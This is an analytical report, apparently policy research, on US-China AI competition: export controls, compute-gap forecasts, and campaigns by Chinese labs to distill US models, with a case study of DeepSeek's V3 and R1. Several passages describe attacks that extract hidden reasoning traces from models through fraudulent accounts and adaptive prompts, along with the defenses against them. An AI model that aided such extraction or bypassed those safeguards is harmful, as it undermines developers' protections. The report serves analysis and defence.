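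Beijing's conduct also weakens Huang's argument. When Washington allowed sales of the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and when Washington later allowed sales of the H200, they restricted imports. They were evidently pursuing self-sufficiency even when US chips were available. Huang's supporters can answer that Chinese officials had learned from years of US restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. That is plausible, but it also suggests that resuming sales now would not make China dependent again.

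In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) proposes that the United States use the controls as a bargaining tool, threatening to restrict trade to get a deal that slows AI development in both countries. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

The current lag doesn't show whether Chinese labs would catch up if US labs slowed down, either under a deal of this kind or alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese labs achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, such as smuggled chips and the outputs of US models. Chinese labs would slow down along with US labs if the American contribution is large, and would catch up if it is small.

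### How Chinese analysts see it

Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times mostly accept that the controls hold back China's most advanced models, but think that such models are only part of the competition. Xiang Ligang, a telecom industry expert, said that the gap between the best Chinese and US models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. He thought that China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available.

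Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said that the H200 is most useful for running language models, and that chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon can already do much of that work. Ma Jihua, another telecom analyst, expected Nvidia's halt in shipments to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. China's commerce ministry took a harsher position, saying on November 17 that the US limits on remote access interfered with normal trade and disrupted the world's chip supply.

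The Chinese lab leaders who spoke in Beijing were less confident about the frontier. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, warned against taking too much comfort from the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. Tang said the gap "might still be widening", because most US models are closed.

### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how two opposite US policies would change the compute gap. Under a transactional policy, President Trump would let Chinese companies rent US chips through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the government would restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licenses for H200 exports. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, because nobody knows how quickly China will increase its own chip production. The figures show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms,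 including what those firms rent abroad:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement would roughly double the gap in 2027, which would otherwise be about six- or sevenfold. By 2030, the effect of enforcement depends mostly on how well Chinese factories do. If they do badly, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a far larger lead than the transactional policy does, but the difference is much smaller if they do well.

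These figures can be used to test Huang's argument. Suppose he is right that strict enforcement would make China's chip industry succeed and that the transactional policy would keep it weak. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead in the meantime. Huang's case would have to rest on Nvidia's lost revenue and on the years after 2030, when US export controls could no longer restrain China's chip industry. If Chinese output stays weak under both policies, strict enforcement produces a gap more than three times as large as the transactional policy does.

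The version of the lag formula in which both sides keep adding chips gives a lag of about five months for a threefold gap and nearly 13 months for a 17-fold gap. These figures are rough because neither compute nor methods are certain to keep improving at recent rates until 2030.

Rhodium expects the administration to waver between the two policies rather than settle on either, because of fears of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House. It also thinks any coherent policy must first close off chip smuggling and unregulated chip rental. A government that can't control these has little to offer in a deal, since Chinese companies can get the chips without one.

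### Forecasts for 2027

After the November 2026 rule on remote access, several forecasts pointed to a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, also gave nine months, up from three to six. The two appeared within two days and may draw on the same source. CNBC reported that limits on Nvidia chips and on distillation could widen the gap through 2027, according to Tao. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that experts quoted by the news agency AFP expected less access to chips in the short term but a stronger effort by China to make its own.

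The lag could plausibly grow from six months to nine. The lag formula gives the same three-month increase for a doubling of the compute gap, and Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double that gap.

However, earlier predictions of a wider gap appear to have been wrong. In July 2025, CNAS expected the gap to grow, and in January 2026, Tang suspected that it was already growing, but most measurements showed a shorter lag in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. Smuggling chips and renting them abroad probably helped Chinese labs avoid falling further behind. The forecasts of November 2026 have a better basis because the US government is now restricting rentals and US labs are making distillation harder.

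How much the rule slows Chinese labs will depend on enforcement. Moonshot's warning of a 12-month interval between models is based on losing all its foreign compute, but BIS will consider licenses case by case and the rule exempts small sites. Demand shows early signs of falling. The Business Times reported that data centers in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour.

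If Moonshot's interval between releases did double, a lag measured on the day of a release might not reflect the harm. Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and up to a year old just before its replacement arrived. Users of Chinese models would fall further behind between releases unless another Chinese lab released a comparable model in the meantime.

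## How much can a lab learn by training on a rival's outputs?

Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, can quickly teach a model a new kind of task. It does not replace pretraining, and it replaces only part of the practice a model gets in reinforcement learning. US security agencies call distillation the core of how Chinese labs develop their models. Some researchers who build models think this is exaggerated, and the known amounts of distillation data partly support their view.

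### How a lab distills a model

A lab that wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs, for example, might do the following:

1. It collects prompts that describe bugs, along with tests that show whether a fix works.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning traces if it can get them.
3. It throws out bad answers. It may ask for several answers to each prompt and keep only those that pass the test.
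4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the saved text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.
5. It lets the student practice with reinforcement learning. Where no computer test exists, it can give the teacher a list of criteria and have it grade the student's answers.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open US model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that a typical fine-tuning set has about one million prompts and that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get. Labs also use strong models for routine work, such as cleaning up and rewriting data they already have.

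The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 7 percent. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training minimizes

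loss = −Σ p log q

where the sum covers every possible next token. A customer who sees only the finished text knows that the teacher picked Canberra, but not how likely Sydney was. Training on that text minimizes

loss = −log q(chosen token)

Averaged over many samples, the loss from training on the teacher's text equals the loss from training on its full output probabilities. In principle, then, text alone can teach the same thing, but the student needs many more samples. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that commercial APIs do not give customers the information the original distillation method requires. The practice US labs complain about is therefore better described as training on synthetic data.

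A lab can still use the original method with any model whose weights it holds, including its own and other labs' open-weight models. In one newer variant, the student model writes an answer and several teacher models assign probabilities to each of its tokens. Closed US models can't serve as teachers this way.

### What Anthropic found

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

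| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and ways to answer politically sensitive questions without breaking censorship rules |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and the use of software tools |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which would not be unusual for one busy programmer. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with those of ordinary customers.

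DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to an answer, which produced reasoning traces to train on. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's own traces. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting Claude's outputs. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It said some account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the counts.

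### How much data is that?

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That may be too high. In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, wrote that Chinese companies had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Those words are vague, but they suggest something closer to 1,000 tokens each. The table shows the totals in billions of tokens under each assumption:

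| Lab | 1,000 per exchange | 10,000 per exchange | 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| MiniMax | 13 | 130 | 325 |

DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The highest figure for MiniMax is about 2 percent of that, and the highest for DeepSeek is 0.025 percent. Outputs on this scale can't replace a pretraining corpus.

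Fine-tuning takes much less data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, for example, had 20 billion tokens. Under any of these assumptions, DeepSeek's exchanges contain less than a fifth as many tokens, while MiniMax's contain between two-thirds and 16 times as many. Lambert concluded that the Claude data would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax had enough to meaningfully improve their post-training.

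DeepSeek also appears to have had Claude do only a small amount of grading. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task dozens of times. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges to grade answers, with 64 attempts per task, it would have covered only about 2,300 tasks. Lambert thinks a small team was probably running an experiment.

These totals include only what Anthropic detected on its own service. The labs may have taken more from Anthropic without being caught, and more from OpenAI and Google.

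### How many chips does it take?

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because a lab needs advanced chips to do it at scale. But the fine-tuning step needs few chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, counting only the parameters the model uses for that token. For MiniMax's M2 model that is about 10 billion, so one pass through the highest estimate of its Claude data would take

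6 × 10 billion × 325 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 13,500 hours. A data center with 758 H100s, about the size at which the November rule on remote access begins to apply, could finish in 18 hours.

Chip controls limit the stages before and after training on a rival's outputs far more than they limit that training itself. A lab needs chips first to pretrain a student model good enough to learn from the outputs, and afterwards for reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading US labs, also says the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the lab obtains and partly on how much compute the lab has.

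### What the student gains

A small number of good examples can matter a lot at the start of reinforcement learning. A model learns from its successes, so it learns little from a task at which it almost never succeeds. Suppose it makes 64 attempts and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6 percent

If a few thousand examples from a teacher raise the success rate to 1 in 10, the chance becomes

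1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9 percent

The student can then improve through its own practice. Even *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* accepts that frontier models' outputs are very useful for this "cold start". Lambert expects the benefit to be largest when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where US models are far ahead.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to improve a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One version was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and solved 47 percent of the problems on AIME, a US mathematics contest. The other was trained only by fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, mostly from DeepSeek's own R1, and solved 72.6 percent. R1 itself solved 79.8 percent. For a fairly small model, then, training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better than reinforcement learning, but it did not fully close the gap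 with the stronger model.

DeepSeek owned the teacher in that experiment and had its full reasoning traces, but a lab that distills a closed model often gets only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI tested how much this matters by fine-tuning some models on exact traces and others on summaries, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The models trained on exact traces generally did better on hacking tests. When the models could use more compute to answer, further reinforcement learning did not eliminate that advantage, at least in the amount OpenAI tried.

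Lambert gives several reasons to expect distillation to matter less over time. Labs now get more of a model's performance from reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and a rival's answers can't replace them. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. The builders of Olmo and OpenThoughts, another open project, had trouble using the newest models as teachers and often got better results from smaller ones. Sometimes a teacher's outputs make the student worse.

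If training on a weaker open-weight model's outputs works nearly as well, blocking access to Claude or ChatGPT will hinder Chinese labs less. But OpenAI's experiment suggests that good traces from a closed model provide a benefit that later training doesn't easily replace.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' development work and greatly reduces their costs.

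The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that the companies' models depended on US outputs. But billions of tokens is a normal amount for fine-tuning and very little compared with a pretraining corpus. The agencies may have classified evidence, but the scale they describe shows only that the companies valued US outputs.

Some of the details also raise doubts. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI's license allows others to build on. They also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software, which may break Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation.

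The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and switched it off for part of that time. MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model shows that a lab can start collecting data within a day, so Moonshot could have used some Fable 5 data in the last stages of training. Still, Fable 5 seems unlikely to account for much of K3's ability.

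ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The agencies do not name ByteDance among the six companies, and in March 2026 it had the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. If it kept to the ban, a Chinese company can do well on that leaderboard without distilling its rivals' models. But ByteDance is much richer than Moonshot or MiniMax and can rent far more chips, so its success doesn't show that they could have managed without distillation.

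*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a blog post from Interconnected, predicts such a split. It argues that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own. CNAS sees a more serious threat, arguing that distillation helps China follow US labs even faster. These positions are partly compatible, because distillation could shorten the lag by a few months for some labs without being the main source of their ability.

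### Defenses and their costs

US labs have recently concentrated on protecting reasoning traces. Many models show customers only a summary of their reasoning, or none at all, but some distillers have found ways to make a model reveal the hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it stopped one such campaign in July 2026. Over two days, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of this activity but published no evidence. Most of the activity came after Moonshot had announced K3, so it could have helped K3.1 Pro more than K3.

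OpenAI described its new defenses on November 20 in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It tested them with automated attacks that adapted to each defense:

| Target of the attack | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker who needed about two attempts to recover earlier reasoning now needs about 500. For current reasoning, the number has risen from about four to about 110. Each attempt costs money and gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, though, and a Chinese lab may think of attacks that OpenAI's software did not try.

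Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods reduced the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. The benefit to distillers probably fell by less than the amount of data, because the first examples improve a model the most. One percent of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would still be 130,000, far more than the 1,000 examples that can be enough for fine-tuning.

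Hiding the traces prevents customers from checking how the model reached an answer and deprives researchers of useful data. Lambert recalls that important early research on reasoning used the traces Google's Gemini once showed, and suspects that Google hid them for fear of distillation. A lab can also partly replace hidden traces by using another model to write plausible reasoning that leads from a question to a known answer.

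Account checks make it harder for resellers to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic tightened its checks on the programs for students, security researchers and startups, which distillers had often abused. Honest students and startups now face more checks too. OpenAI says it has taken action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

A developer can also give suspected distillers worse answers, as the three agencies recommend. This risks harming honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 99 percent of distillers but also flags 1 percent of honest customers. It would flag about ten honest customers for every distiller. Those customers may never find out why their code is subtly worse, whereas they could complain if they lost their accounts. The altered answers also have to pass inspection, since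 the agencies say that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect. Making answers more random harms honest customers and hardly affects the model trained on them, so researchers are looking for changes that make a reasoning trace bad training data but keep it useful to readers.

Sharing information between companies is less intrusive, and it can help expose a campaign that looks harmless to each company because the lab spreads its prompts across several services. OpenAI shares warning signs with other developers, and after the July campaign it passed information to the Frontier Model Forum because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness. By then, several Chinese labs had already collected large amounts of data, which no defense can recover.

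### What the law allows

A developer can easily close an account for breach of contract, but suing a Chinese lab that bought access from a reseller would be much harder. Copyright offers little help because the US Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote by itself.

Trade-secret law might help protect hidden reasoning traces, but a developer would have trouble arguing that the answers it sends to millions of customers are secret. A lab accused of taking the traces could reply that it was reverse engineering, which the law allows. But the law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, so using false identities would weaken that defense. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing trade-secret and computer-crime laws are probably not enough to stop industrial-scale campaigns.

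The White House addressed the problem in an April 23, 2026 memorandum signed by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the administration promised to help US companies identify distillation campaigns. Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). His assessment is more modest than the one the three agencies gave in September.

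H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go further by requiring the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the companies responsible, and by authorizing sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22. Like the bills on chips, it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends.

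The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Developers write those terms and can change them, so they would partly decide which conduct could lead to sanctions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the US think tank IAPS, asks the government to link its policy on distillation to access to advanced chips. Fine-tuning on stolen outputs takes few chips, so losing access to them would do little to stop the copying itself, but it could deter labs that need chips for other work.

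Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their own rules in November. Anthropic's policy of November 12 ties access to a user's location and a company's ownership. For example, a company in Singapore whose owners are in China can't use Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that month's changes as clarifications, and Anthropic had already refused to sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI restricted resellers. Since November 20, it has required services that give users direct access to its models to get its approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

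Identity checks may shut out people the rules allow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users say they lost their accounts after verifying a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Anthropic's published rule concerns location and ownership, not nationality. If the users' reports are accurate, Anthropic may have treated a passport as evidence of where a person lives.

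### Objections to the campaign against distillation

Many people find it hypocritical for US labs to complain, because these labs trained their own models on books and websites without asking the authors. Fortune (2026) described the reaction to Anthropic's disclosure as a dispute over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

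If a developer may learn from a novelist's text without permission, it is hard to see why a competitor commits theft merely by distilling the developer's model, which means learning from its outputs. The developer has a better complaint about how the competitor got those outputs, which was through fake accounts and broken agreements. That complaint supports closing the accounts and perhaps punishing fraud, but it gives less support to treating any use of a model's outputs as theft.

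In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert agrees that US labs should stop Chinese companies from breaking into hidden reasoning, but calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term because it could make an ordinary research method look illegitimate. Academics and small developers in the United States also train on the outputs of models they don't own, and used to worry about violating the terms of use. Lambert knows of no case in which a company has acted against one of them, but they would have more to fear under a law that relied on those terms.

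US labs answer that distillation is also a safety problem, because a student model can learn a dangerous skill without learning when to refuse. Anthropic says that Z.ai distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models. This concern is serious, but a lab that developed the same abilities independently and published the weights would create a similar danger, since others could remove the model's safeguards. A lab that distills can also reduce the danger, as Moonshot did when it weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities before publishing the weights.

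Chinese critics question the motive behind the accusations. An analysis from Fudan University describes the campaign as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation" and argues that a technical dispute became a policy matter because Americans were uneasy about China's progress, especially its open-source models. US labs do have a commercial reason to discredit cheaper competitors, so it is reasonable to ask them for better evidence, particularly when they name a company without publishing any, as OpenAI did with Moonshot. But that motive doesn't show that the accusations are false, and three US companies and three government agencies have made similar ones.

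## Did DeepSeek reinvent, copy or steal?

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, in January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on contest mathematics and programming, only four months after OpenAI had first let customers try o1. DeepSeek could have managed this by independent reinvention, using its own research and published work. It could also have trained on US models' outputs, used stolen methods or used stolen weights. A lab can do several of these at once, but each should leave different evidence:

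| Explanation | Evidence one would expect |
|---|---|
| Independent reinvention | Earlier papers that lead up to the model, accounts of failed attempts, and outsiders who get similar results from the published recipe |
| Training on US models' outputs | Heavy use of US models by people linked to DeepSeek before the release, and gains in skills that those models already had |
| Stolen methods | Techniques with no published forerunners, or an intruder, document or former employee linking DeepSeek to a US lab |
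| Stolen weights | A model with the same structure as a US one and similar numbers in it, or signs that someone copied very large files |

The public evidence for reinvention is strong, both for V3's design and for the way R1 learned to reason. DeepSeek may also have trained these first versions on the outputs of US models, but the evidence of such training is much stronger for its later models.

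### V3's design

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Most layers of such a model contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (8 out of 256 in V3). V3 therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, about one in 18, for each token, and costs far less to train and run than its full size suggests.

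Routers tend to favor a few experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable number, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After each training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

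V3 also saves memory when it generates text. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to, and for long texts this record takes up a lot of a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs the details when it needs them.

To speed up training, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Chips can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, but rounding errors may build up and spoil the model. Other researchers had trained smaller models this way, and DeepSeek says V3 was the first demonstration on an extremely large one. Its engineers also arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating. This was especially useful on the H800, because Nvidia had slowed the links between these chips to comply with US export rules.

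Most of these ideas had appeared in print before OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024:

| Idea | Earlier publication |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google's GShard (2020) and DeepSeek's own version (January 2024) |
| Compressed attention | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | Gloeckle and colleagues (2024) |
| GRPO, the learning algorithm behind R1 | DeepSeek researchers (February 2024) |

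*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes from this history that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough". One would expect a lab that did its own research to leave a trail of papers like this. But the papers reveal little about the training data, because a lab with an original design can still fine-tune its model on ChatGPT's answers.

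### What V3 cost

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts for 119,000, and post-training for only 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total is

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

This figure can be checked against the size of the model. DeepSeek says it used 14.8 trillion tokens, which at six operations per active parameter for each token comes to

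6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged

3.3 × 10²⁴ / 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 340 trillion operations a second

That is about 17 percent of the H800's top speed on 8-bit numbers, or 35 percent on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek therefore did not need implausible efficiency. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders can't verify how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many as it reported, pretraining would have cost about $10.7 million instead of $5.3 million.

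Training R1 added little to the cost. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train an experimental version called R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. With another 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data, this came to $294,000 at the same rental price. Training V3 and R1 together therefore cost about $5.9 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, so anyone who took it for the whole cost of developing V3 misread it. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs accounted for about 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek was similar, its total R&D compute spending would have been roughly $26 million to $61 million, excluding salaries.

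NSA, CISA and FBI instead call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling US models. That cost was probably small. R1's main fine-tuning set had about 805,000 examples and 4.3 billion tokens. Even if DeepSeek had bought all those tokens from a US lab, at an assumed $60 per million, it would have paid about $260,000. Distillation would have saved DeepSeek more by sparing it the research that went into the US model, but the cost of that research would not appear in DeepSeek's accounts anyway.

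The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, sees a contradiction between the low reported cost and the allegations of copying. It suggests in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that DeepSeek may have relied on Western models rather than its own hardware. But copied outputs could not replace compute, though they could make V3 a better model for the amount used. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens takes the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations wherever the text comes from.

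### How R1-Zero learned to reason

R1-Zero is the best evidence about where R1's reasoning came from, because DeepSeek says it trained this model to reason without showing it any worked solutions in post-training. The training went as follows:

1. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, which is V3 after pretraining and before any fine-tuning.
2. It gave the model questions whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer.
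3. The model made 16 attempts at each question.
4. A program scored each attempt for a correct answer and for following the required format. It did not judge the reasoning.
5. The software compared each score with the average of the 16.
6. It then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Limits on each adjustment kept the model from changing too abruptly.

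DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, so the model learned from about 5.3 million attempts. The comparison in the fifth step gives the algorithm its name, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are correct, those 4 score 1 and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the scores. GRPO doesn't need this network, which saves memory and compute.

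If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero, so the base model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME contest. It succeeded with models of 32 billion or more parameters.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7 percent. Its reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model rarely used "wait" early in training but used it much more after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls one passage where the model uses the word an "aha moment". The change may not have been entirely spontaneous, because at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of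 an answer, and answer lengths and scores both jumped.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same account and was peer-reviewed before *Nature* published it.

### Could the base model have learned reasoning from OpenAI?

A model's pretraining data can contain worked solutions even when its developers leave them out of post-training. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of step-by-step reasoning. V3-Base may therefore have picked up some skills from OpenAI indirectly, and reinforcement learning may have brought out habits the model already had.

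It probably did not learn them from o1, though. DeepSeek says V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The web pages would have contained answers from older models such as GPT-4o, which scored 9.3 percent on the 2024 AIME. V3-Base scored 15.6 percent before reinforcement learning began. GPT-4o's answers may have taught V3-Base useful patterns, but copying them could hardly have produced a score of 77.9 percent.

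DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 appeared. On the 2024 AIME, Alibaba's fine-tuned version scored 7.9 percent and the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning scored 22.3 percent. On the 2025 contest, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba released the model, the scores were 4.6 and 18.1 percent.

The experiment shows that the method works on a model that could not have seen o1's answers. It does not rule out help from older US models, and 22.3 percent is far below R1's score. DeepSeek's failure with its own 7-billion-parameter model suggests that the method needs a base model that is already good at mathematics.

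### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English partway through. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning and had the resulting model generate new solutions. It kept about 600,000 correct ones and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

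If DeepSeek secretly used US outputs, it could have put them into either of the fine-tuning sets. The scores at each stage indicate how much that could have mattered:

| Test | R1-Zero | V3-Base after fine-tuning on the first few thousand examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
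| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of answers to everyday requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

After fine-tuning on the first few thousand examples, the model was worse than R1-Zero at mathematics and science. Reinforcement learning then restored most of the lost mathematical ability, and the final R1 was slightly better than R1-Zero at mathematics and somewhat worse at science. The fine-tuning data, whatever it contained, added little to these abilities. R1's main gains over R1-Zero were in programming and everyday answers. Copying US models could have helped DeepSeek there, since those models were good at writing helpful, well-organized replies.

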